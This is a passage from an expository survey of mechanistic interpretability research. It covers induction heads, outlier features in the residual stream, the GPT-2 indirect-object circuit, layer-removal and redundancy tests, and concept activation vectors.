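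Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the heads compute them. In a two-layer model, a second-layer head compares two positions using 13 terms on each side, giving another 169 combinations per head. One of these combinations produces what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a passage, an induction head at the next "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token. It can find "Dursley" because a first-layer head has already added to each position a record of the token before it, and the record at "Dursley" is "Mr". An analysis with fixed patterns would show only the copying of "Dursley". A correction to the article later reported that a software bug had hidden some further combinations of heads in this model.

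MLP layers prevent the expansion altogether, because a nonlinearity cannot be multiplied out. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### A crowded bottleneck

Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to be unusually hard to interpret because far more neurons communicate through it than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Just as many neurons will read from it later. Elhage and colleagues therefore classed the stream as a bottleneck activation. They supposed that its messages must overlap in superposition, and preferred to study virtual weights rather than the stream directly.

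The transformer's residual stream fits awkwardly with the idea in the survey by Gilpin and colleagues that the data flowing through bottlenecks are the natural thing to explain. Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the stream, so a full account of it between two layers, at all token positions, would leave nothing out. But for the same reason, the stream may be crowded. In a ResNet, a researcher could at least start with the channels, since a nonlinearity gave some reason to treat them as separate parts.

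The factor of 100 probably exaggerates the crowding, because it includes every neuron that could write to the stream, and many are inactive on any one input. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information from the stream and writing its negative.

### Do the stream's axes mean anything?

Nothing in the transformer's design makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream special. If we multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, and every weight matrix that reads from it by the inverse, Rᵀ, then a virtual weight W_I W_O becomes W_I RᵀR W_O, which equals the original. The network gives the same outputs, although the coordinates of the stream have changed. On this reasoning the stream has no privileged basis, and there is no more reason to expect its 17th coordinate to have a meaning than to expect a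 random direction to have one.

Trained models do not fit this prediction. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates at some point went above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range.

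To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is sensitive to rare large values:

κ = mean[(x − μ)⁴] / (mean[(x − μ)²])²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one activation vector, and μ is their mean. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, for which κ is 3. A single outlier can raise κ far above that. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 20, κ is about 74. A random rotation would spread that 20 over all the coordinates, changing a typical one by only about 0.56, and κ would fall back to about 3. In the real model κ was far above 3, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

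| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which treats coordinates separately | Train with a version that has one scale for all coordinates and does not subtract their mean | Outliers as strong as before or stronger |
| Rounding of numbers when the model runs | Rotate the weights of a trained model | Almost no change in its loss |
| Rounding of numbers during training | Train with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers | Training goes just as well, and κ in the stream is about 3 |

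In one version of the last test, all layers shared one rotation, and the outliers disappeared from the stream but appeared in the rotated vectors that the layers computed with. In the other version, every layer had a different rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. The outliers therefore line up with the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only if the layers share those axes.

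This left Adam, the usual method for training transformers, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the change to each parameter by that parameter's own recent gradients (the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest). If the first gradient for two parameters is (3, 4), plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3:4, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. In rotated axes, where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam changes only the first parameter and so moves along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had ruled out alternatives without training a model any other way.

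Caples and Neuhaus later ran the missing comparison between Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a model with 12 million parameters. The model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve with Adam, but stayed close to the bell curve's value throughout training with SGD. SGD did need about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause.

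A larger set of experiments complicates that conclusion. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters. One of their changes was OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's scaling and then rotates the result back. They also modified the softmax, the function that makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it often attends to the first token. The modified softmax lets it attend to almost nothing.

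| Training method | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale for all coordinates | modified | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | one scale | modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm, one scale per coordinate | modified | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | ordinary | 323.0 |

The first three rows confirm that the training method matters. The last two show that outliers can return without ordinary Adam. With the ordinary softmax, the outliers that return are mostly at the first token. In a longer run, kurtosis was 446 there and 20 at other positions. The fourth row also weakens the evidence from the 2023 test of layer normalisation. That test removed one possible cause while Adam was still producing outliers, so it could not show that normalisation does not cause outliers by itself. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features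 in Neural Network Training* (2024) also reports that, in a small image classifier, normalisation raises kurtosis with both Adam and SGD, and that kurtosis is always higher with Adam.

Adam may also benefit from the axes it is given. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that it trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. In 2023, rotating only the residual stream had not caused this harm. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a newer training method, Muon, is as insensitive to such rotations as gradient descent, at least in the simple factored model the paper analyses.

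The outliers are less useful for interpretability than the term "privileged basis" suggests. Kaul and colleagues found them in the same coordinates whatever the text, so they are unlikely to represent anything about the text. *S2D* (2026), which reviews this evidence, also concludes that their size is mostly a by-product of training. Having outliers does not make these few coordinates of the stream readable units like the snow and tree detectors in VGG-16.

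### A circuit of 26 heads

Even if the residual stream has no obvious units, the attention heads that write to it may serve as units. The most detailed early test used unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, finds the right name, a task called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, probably because ranking the right name above every other word is harder than ranking it above one other name.

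Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They paired each sentence with one that had three unrelated names. They then took one head's output on the second sentence and inserted it into the model's run on the first, but only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. If this lowered the right name's score relative to the wrong name's, the head contributed directly to the difference between the scores. They used the same method, which they called path patching, to find heads that influenced those heads. The 26 heads they found fall into seven classes.

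| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 9 in these three classes | Record "John" at the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | | Send the same signal, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
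| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Several experiments support these labels. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also changed the repeated name and its position separately, and found that the signal from the S-inhibition heads contained both, but position had the larger effect. The heads thus mostly transmit the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself.

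Three checks tested the circuit as a whole:

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the full model. With every other head set to its average value on the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the original difference between the names.
- Completeness asks whether circuit and model still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search that chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, against an original difference of 3.56.
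- Minimality asks whether every head matters in some situation. For each one, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads whose removal made it worth at least 1% of the original difference.

Their completeness test is stricter than the one Arora and colleagues later used for neurons. The later test corresponds to removing the entire circuit. The circuit's failure in the search means that the 26 heads leave out something the model can use. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46) but failed even the easier completeness tests.

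The circuit suggested a way to mislead the model. If repeating "John" steers the name movers away from that name, repeating "Mary" should make the model err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

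The explanation is narrow. The average values that replaced the other heads still carried the sentence's grammar, so the circuit explains which name the model predicts but not why it predicts a name at all. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers intact, and removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they had missed none. The difference between the names fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had taken over. Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The rest had varied patterns, including two that attended equally to both names and copied both. Wang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches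 off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

When later heads compensate for a removed head, simple ablation understates that head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right name, and removing it leads later heads to add 1.8 more than before. Ablation then gives an effect of 0.2, although the head contributed 2 in the intact model. Path patching avoids this problem for direct effects because it holds the other heads at their original values. Mueller and colleagues cite two further studies that found heads compensating for one another, so the problem is not limited to one task. They connect it with preemption, the philosophical term for one cause keeping a second from having its effect. For example, a shooter who hits a target first caused it to fall, even if a second shooter would have hit it a moment later.

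The backup heads hardly matter in the intact model but become essential once the name mover heads are removed, so a head's importance depends on which other heads are working.

### Several roles in one head

A head can also do more than one job. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, induction heads copied the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The induction heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit did this too on random repeated text, but in the name task later heads used their output to locate the first "John". A label based on one task would have missed the other job. Mueller and colleagues go further and call attention heads "almost always polysemantic". Unlike a neuron, a head writes a whole vector, so it can carry several pieces of information at once.

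Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided heads and MLP layers into smaller pieces with singular value decomposition, which rewrites any table of weights as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one number from its input along a direction v, scales it by σ, and writes the result along a direction u. The v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions. In GPT-2 small, the table that determines a head's attention has 64 such pieces. The table that determines what the head writes has 65, because Ahmad and colleagues included the constant terms.

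They then trained a mask, one number between 0 and 1 for each piece, to keep as few pieces as possible with little change to the model's predictions. When the mask removed a piece of a head's output or of an MLP layer, that piece received its input from an altered sentence instead. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities moved (0 means not at all), and exact match is the share of cases where the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one.

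| Task | Pieces removed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, reduced and full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Pronoun gender | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Choosing a greater number | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | – |

About 9% of the pieces are enough to imitate the model fairly well on indirect objects, and heads from the known circuit kept far more of their pieces than other heads did. The pieces the mask selected also did better than the method's baselines, which used the largest pieces or random ones. But the results for numbers are poor. With an exact match of 0.33, the reduced model gave a different answer from the original two times out of three, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning had "minimal impact".

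Ahmad and colleagues described the roles of three pieces of head 9.6, one of the three name movers. The first responds positively to names (3.52 on average) and negatively to words for actions (−4.44). The second also responds to names, but more strongly at first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. The third responds almost only to the first token of the text. Similar pieces turned up in other heads and on other tasks, so the third may reflect the general tendency of heads to attend to the first token more than it helps find names.

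These findings show that one head can respond to different things along different directions, but they do not yet show that it performs three separate jobs. Ahmad and colleagues named the roles in head 9.6 from activations, and acknowledge that they did not establish how each direction affects the model as a whole. Their best causal evidence comes from the pronoun task, where changing the strength of a direction switched the prediction between "he" and "she" every time.

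Singular directions also have a weakness as parts, because the decomposition always makes them perpendicular, even if the model's real functions are not. If a head used two overlapping directions for two jobs, the method would mix them. Ahmad and colleagues list the fixed directions as a limitation and note that splitting each table separately can miss computations that several heads carry out together.

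## Removing and reordering layers to test whether they are separate steps, 2016 to 2026

Architecture diagrams show layers in a row, as if each carried out one step of the computation and passed its result to the next. Researchers have tested this picture by deleting and swapping layers in trained networks. If each layer is a separate step, these changes should affect a network much as deleting or swapping lines affects a program.

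### Deleting and shuffling layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two trained image networks without retraining them. Both sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. One was a plain 15-layer VGG-style network with 128 channels in every layer, so that any layer could be removed. The other was a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks. To delete a block, Veit and colleagues dropped the change F(x) that it computes and passed on its input x.

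Deleting any one layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting any one of most blocks in the ResNet made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the grid raised the error modestly. A 200-layer ResNet for ImageNet gave similar results.

Removing more blocks raised the error gradually. A ResNet of this design misclassified 6.1% of the test images with all 54 blocks in place and about 20% with 10 removed. Veit and colleagues called this a slight drop in performance, although the errors had more than tripled. Removing 20 blocks reduced performance severely. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

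Deleting a layer from a plain network changes the next layer's input more than deleting a block from a ResNet does. In the plain network, the layer after the gap receives activations in a form that did not occur in training, so it may fail even if the missing layer did little useful work. In the ResNet, all blocks between two changes of grid size add to one running sum, so the next block receives nearly its usual input. The plain network's collapse is therefore evidence that its layers depend on the exact form of their input, as in the co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found, but it does not show that every layer performed an essential step.

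### A network as many short paths

Veit and colleagues explained the ResNet's tolerance by writing out its formula. For two blocks, the output is

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

At each block of a ResNet, information can go through the block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, while deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only path.

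In a 54-block network, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient that reached the input along single random paths, 1,000 for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After weighting by the number of paths of each length, they concluded that nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most of its paths were about this long. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

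Short paths are also more likely than long ones to survive a deletion. A path through x of the 54 blocks avoids one randomly deleted block with probability (54 − x)/54, which is 91% for a path of 5 blocks and 50% for a path of 27. After ten deletions, these probabilities fall to 34% and 0.04%.

The paper's title compares the paths to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose answers are averaged. The comparison fits the gradual rise in error, but the paths are not separate parts. Suppose x is 1, the first block computes F₁(x) = −2 × ReLU(x), and the second computes F₂(x) = ReLU(x). The second block receives 1 − 2 = −1, so F₂ outputs 0. If the two paths into the block were independent, F₂ would output ReLU(1) + ReLU(−2) = 1. How a block responds to one path therefore depends on what arrives along the others. The deletions show that a ResNet can do without almost any single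 block, but they do not divide it into smaller networks that could be explained one by one.

### Measuring the similarity of layers

If a network can do without a layer, the layer may be changing very little. A cheap way to look for such layers is to compare activations, and the usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, used its linear form. The researcher runs the same inputs through the network, records the activations at two layers as tables H₁ and H₂ with one row per input, and subtracts the mean of each column. Then

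CKA = ‖H₂ᵀH₁‖² / (‖H₁ᵀH₁‖ × ‖H₂ᵀH₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the inputs lie in the same arrangement at both layers, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale.

Men and colleagues introduced Block Influence to choose which layers to remove. A layer's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near 0.

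CKA and Block Influence can both miss a small change that matters. Suppose the activations have three coordinates. The first two each hold a binary digit, written as 10 or −10, and the third is 0. A layer leaves the digits alone and sets the third coordinate to 1 if they agree and to −1 if they differ. Over the four possible inputs, the CKA between the layer's input and output is above 0.9999, and its Block Influence is 0.0025. By either score, the layer would look removable. Yet later layers may need the new third coordinate, which no weighted sum of the two digits can produce.

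High CKA between layers is common in language models. Usama and Jung compared all pairs of layers in thirteen models and counted the pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8. In work on removing layers from language models, "layer" means a whole transformer block, made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer. The total numbers of pairs in the table are calculated from the number of layers in each model.

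| Model | Layers | Similar neighbouring pairs | Similar pairs further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 |

Usama and Jung emphasised that non-adjacent layers form 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar pairs as adjacent layers do. This is mostly because there are far more non-adjacent pairs, and adjacent layers are still more likely to be similar. In SmolLM3-3B, 93% of non-adjacent pairs pass the similarity threshold, so we learn little about a particular pair from knowing that it passes.

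Their compression experiment shows that similar layers are not interchangeable, because the choice of which layer to keep strongly affected the compressed model's performance. They grouped layers with similar activations, kept one layer from each group so that half the layers remained, and briefly fine-tuned the result. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. (A model that chooses evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10.) LLaMA-3.1-8B reached a perplexity of 35.25 when they kept the layer with the highest Block Influence in each group, and 449.88 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group.

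### Which test of redundancy?

Engineers remove layers mainly to make language models cheaper to run. Usama and Jung report that Men and colleagues found middle layers could be removed with little loss in performance, and that Gromov and colleagues found some models could lose up to half of their layers if the rest were then lightly fine-tuned. Because of the fine-tuning, the second result shows only that the remaining layers can learn to do the job, and the removed layers may have done useful work in the original model.

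Even without fine-tuning, "redundant" can mean several things. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguished two tests that researchers often confuse. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's to test whether the first can substitute for the second. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order. Both tests measure the distance between the layers as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. For replacement, which can be done in either direction, Garcia used the larger divergence.

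The tests can give different results, since swapping two layers may leave the output unchanged even when replacing or deleting either one would change it. Suppose that one layer adds 3 to a number and the next subtracts 1. Swapping them changes nothing, because together they add 2 in either order. Replacing the second with a copy of the first adds 6 instead, and replacing the first with a copy of the second subtracts 2. Deleting the first layer leaves only the subtraction of 1, and deleting the second leaves only the addition of 3.

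Garcia used each test to select layers, removed them and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. With all layers in place, perplexity was 12.09 for Qwen3-8B and 8.31 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table also includes SLEB, an existing method that removes one layer at a time and measures the remaining layers again after each removal.

| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B, 1 of 36 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 of 32 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
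|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | +2.5% | +10.2% | +45.4% | +9.2% | +40.3% | +85.0% |
| Replacement | +11.2% | +48.1% | +116.5% | +9.2% | +39.1% | +84.7% |
| SLEB | +2.5% | +11.2% | +46.2% | +9.2% | +28.3% | +57.2% |
| Block Influence | +2.5% | +20.3% | +259.8% | +24.1% | +489.5% | +764.7% |
| CKA | +9.6% | +24.3% | – | – | – | – |
| One random choice | +6.6% | +17.2% | – | +20.2% | +40.4% | +142.1% |

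On Qwen3-8B, the damage from removing three layers varied by a factor of almost five depending on which test was used to select them. Part of that gap comes from an extra rule that limited the interchange test to layers 15 to 21. Without the rule, removing the three layers selected with that test raised perplexity by 15.3%. One random choice of three layers did less damage than the choices based on CKA and Block Influence, so similarity between activations was a poor guide to which layers to remove here.

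On Llama-3.1-8B, interchange selected layers 24, 25 and 26, while replacement selected 9, 10 and 11. Removing either set did almost the same damage as removing three layers chosen at random (14, 19 and 22). This model therefore has no single set of three spare layers, at least as measured by perplexity on this text.

Garcia recommends interchange as the safer guide for models like Qwen3-8B, but in another of his experiments on that model, replacement distance predicted the damage from removing a layer better than interchange distance did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 across pairs of layers). That comparison used only 24 prompts to score the pairs and 10 text samples to measure the damage. Replacement may also rank most layers well but misrank the few at the top of its list, which are the ones a pruning method removes.

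Layers that behave alike need not have similar weights. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium were the most similar pair when measured by replacing one layer with another. Removing layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised it by 677%.

### Redundant for which task?

Which layers seem most removable depends on how damage is measured. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed 7 or 9 layers from each of three models with about 8 billion parameters. They searched once for the set of layers whose removal did least harm to perplexity on web text, and once for the set that did least harm to a score for how clearly the model favours the right answers to common-sense questions. When they used perplexity, they mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while with the common-sense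 score they removed layers from scattered places.

The table gives average perplexity on three text collections after 7 layers are removed, chosen by the simplest search, which scores each layer once.

| Model | Intact | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10.2 | 19.4 | 40.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 166 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 25.4 | 7,165 |

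A perplexity of 7,165 means that Qwen3 could barely predict ordinary text. Yet the same reduced model averaged 55.4% on six sets of common-sense and science questions, compared with 74.1% for the intact model and about 38% for guessing. The removed layers were essential for predicting text but only partly needed for answering these questions. Garcia found a smaller difference between tasks. Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity by 2.5%. The model kept 95.7% of its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but only 74.9% on LAMBADA, which requires it to produce the exact last word of a passage.

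Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer's redundancy depends on the combination of model, measure and data, and that the choice of these matters more than the search method. When they removed 7 layers from LLaMA 3.1 by the perplexity criterion, all seven search methods gave average perplexities between 19.6 and 21.0. With 9 layers removed, the range widened to between 25.5 and 49.9, so the search method still mattered. They used 64 calibration samples and one random seed throughout, so they did not test how much the selected layers would vary with a different set of samples.

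### Stages of inference

Single layers may be too small to count as steps, but groups of layers might still form stages. Lad and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2024. As summarised in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), early layers combine word pieces into larger units of meaning (detokenisation), and late layers convert the result back into a token to output.

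Zhang, Shen and colleagues looked for an intermediate stage in which a model represents abstract rules. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but use different words. They trained probes to predict the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, using one vocabulary for training and another for testing. The probes worked best on middle layers, and in the same range it became harder to read off which word the model had just received. Removing parts of the middle layers lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks more than removing parts elsewhere. However, they chose those parts by a score based only on how the lengths of the heads' output vectors vary over time, which doesn't measure what the vectors represent.

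The middle layers are therefore the easiest to remove in many pruning studies but the most important for reasoning in this one. Both can be true if ordinary text seldom requires what these layers do. The boundaries between groups of layers are less certain. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that most pairs among layers 3 to 12 could replace each other with little loss in performance, while the first and last layers could not replace any other layer or be replaced with so little loss. Usama and Jung's CKA scores for Qwen2.5-7B instead put layers 0 to 2 in one group with layers 19 to 27, although Lad and colleagues' scheme gives the two ends of a model opposite jobs.

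Extra layers may not add further steps. Zhang, Shen and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a deeper model does not necessarily use its intermediate results more efficiently or compose them into longer chains of reasoning. A deeper model could perform the same steps as a shallower one, with each step spread over more layers. Deleting layers cannot easily show whether a model has more steps or the same steps spread out, because a step spread over three layers may survive the loss of one.

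### When separate removals do not add up

If layers were independent steps, the cost of removing several would be the sum of the costs of removing each. Two parts, A and B, that add to the same total show how this can fail:

| What the parts do | Change without A | Change without B | Sum | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 3 and B adds 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Either one supplies the needed 5 if the other is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
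| A adds 5 and B adds −4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Removing several parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone if the parts back each other up, and less if their effects partly cancel. Real networks show both patterns, as well as cases where the damage equals the sum. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%, while removing all three together raised it by 22.3%.

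In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied three vision models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. They removed every possible run of consecutive layers from the main part of each model, 3,018 cases in all. Most of the removable layers came early, with a second, narrower group near the end, and this pattern held across four data sets and seven measures of error. Within these regions, removing two separate runs increased error by close to the sum of the increases from removing each alone. In language models, removable layers tend to lie in the middle or later, so a layer's depth alone does not show whether it can be removed.

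The largest gap between separate and joint removal comes from a language model that runs some of its layers twice. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model in which layers 7 to 18 can each run a second time before the next layer starts. During training, the model repeated the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of these layers. Repeating all twelve raised the average score on 37 tasks by 3.01 points, and repeating only the first six gave 89% of that gain.

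They then removed what selected second passes add to the residual stream in the model with all twelve repetitions, leaving every first pass in place. They measured the increase in loss in millinats per token, where a millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. The intact model's loss was 1,567 millinats per token.

| Second passes removed | Sum of separate removals | Removed together |
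|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| Layers 8 and 11 | 15.93 | 16.60 |
| Layers 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 | 28.47 | 23.83 |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 |

Adding up the damage from removing each second pass separately would overstate the value of the repetitions by a factor of four. Removing only the second passes of layers 8 and 11 did more damage than removing all twelve, so that damage cannot measure what the two passes contribute. Part of it may come from unfamiliarity, since the model had trained without any repetitions but never with only this pair missing. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had also never trained with only the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 missing, and removing those three together did little damage.

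The gap fits cancellation between layers better than compensation, in which later layers make up for a removed one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. If the layers were backups for each other, removing them together would normally do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. In the intact model, the second passes of layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 write partly against the direction in which the next layer's first pass writes (cosines of −0.45 to −0.38). Zhang, Ding and colleagues caution that neither this alignment nor the gap establishes compensation. The adjacent and spaced groups also contain different layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

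The same difficulty applies to deleting a layer from an ordinary language model, which has usually not run with a layer missing before. If the deletion barely hurts performance, that is good evidence that the network can manage without the layer. But, as with attention heads, the layer may have been idle in the intact network, or it may have done work that other layers took over. To separate these cases, researchers have to record what each later layer writes before and after the removal, or subtract the layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues did in some of their tests on Qwen3.

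## Directions and learned features in place of units, 2018 to 2026

Removing a layer shows how much a network depends on it, but not what its activations represent. Studying single units in image networks partly explained this, but the rotation test did not settle whether a deliberate search would find better directions. Some researchers name a concept first and then look for its direction. Others use a training procedure to choose thousands of directions, and then work out what each one responds to.

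### A direction for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described how to turn a set of examples into a direction:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
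4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

They called this direction a concept activation vector (CAV). The classifier is a linear probe, but where Alain and Bengio wanted a probe's accuracy, Kim and colleagues wanted its weights, which they used to test whether a prediction depends on the concept. For a picture x, they computed

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

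Here f(x) is the layer's activations, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and h is the score that the layers above compute for a class such as "zebra". The gradient ∇h contains the rate at which this score rises with each activation, so S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards the concept.

Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the layer's activations slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −2), then S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the same change would lower the zebra score. The overall sensitivity score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive, so it is 0.8 if 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S. Because this score ignores the size of S, a class that depends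 heavily on stripes and one that barely depends on them could both score 1.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each CAV, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. The concepts that passed in two standard image networks included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and "female" for aprons, although the networks had no classes for gender.

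To check the scores against a known answer, they trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always right for some networks and often wrong for others. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture, and the scores closely matched the results. Saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, did much worse. When 50 people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

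A CAV can contain more than the concept in its name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the direction was sensible, but it also means that the direction includes clothing. The researcher also has to choose the concept beforehand, so the method can miss properties that a network may rely on but nobody has thought to collect pictures of. Kim and colleagues left finding concepts automatically to future work.

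### More features than dimensions

A layer that stores features in superposition has more features than units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a layer can do this in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a layer of two units. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so an active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. The table shows the readings when every active feature has strength 1.

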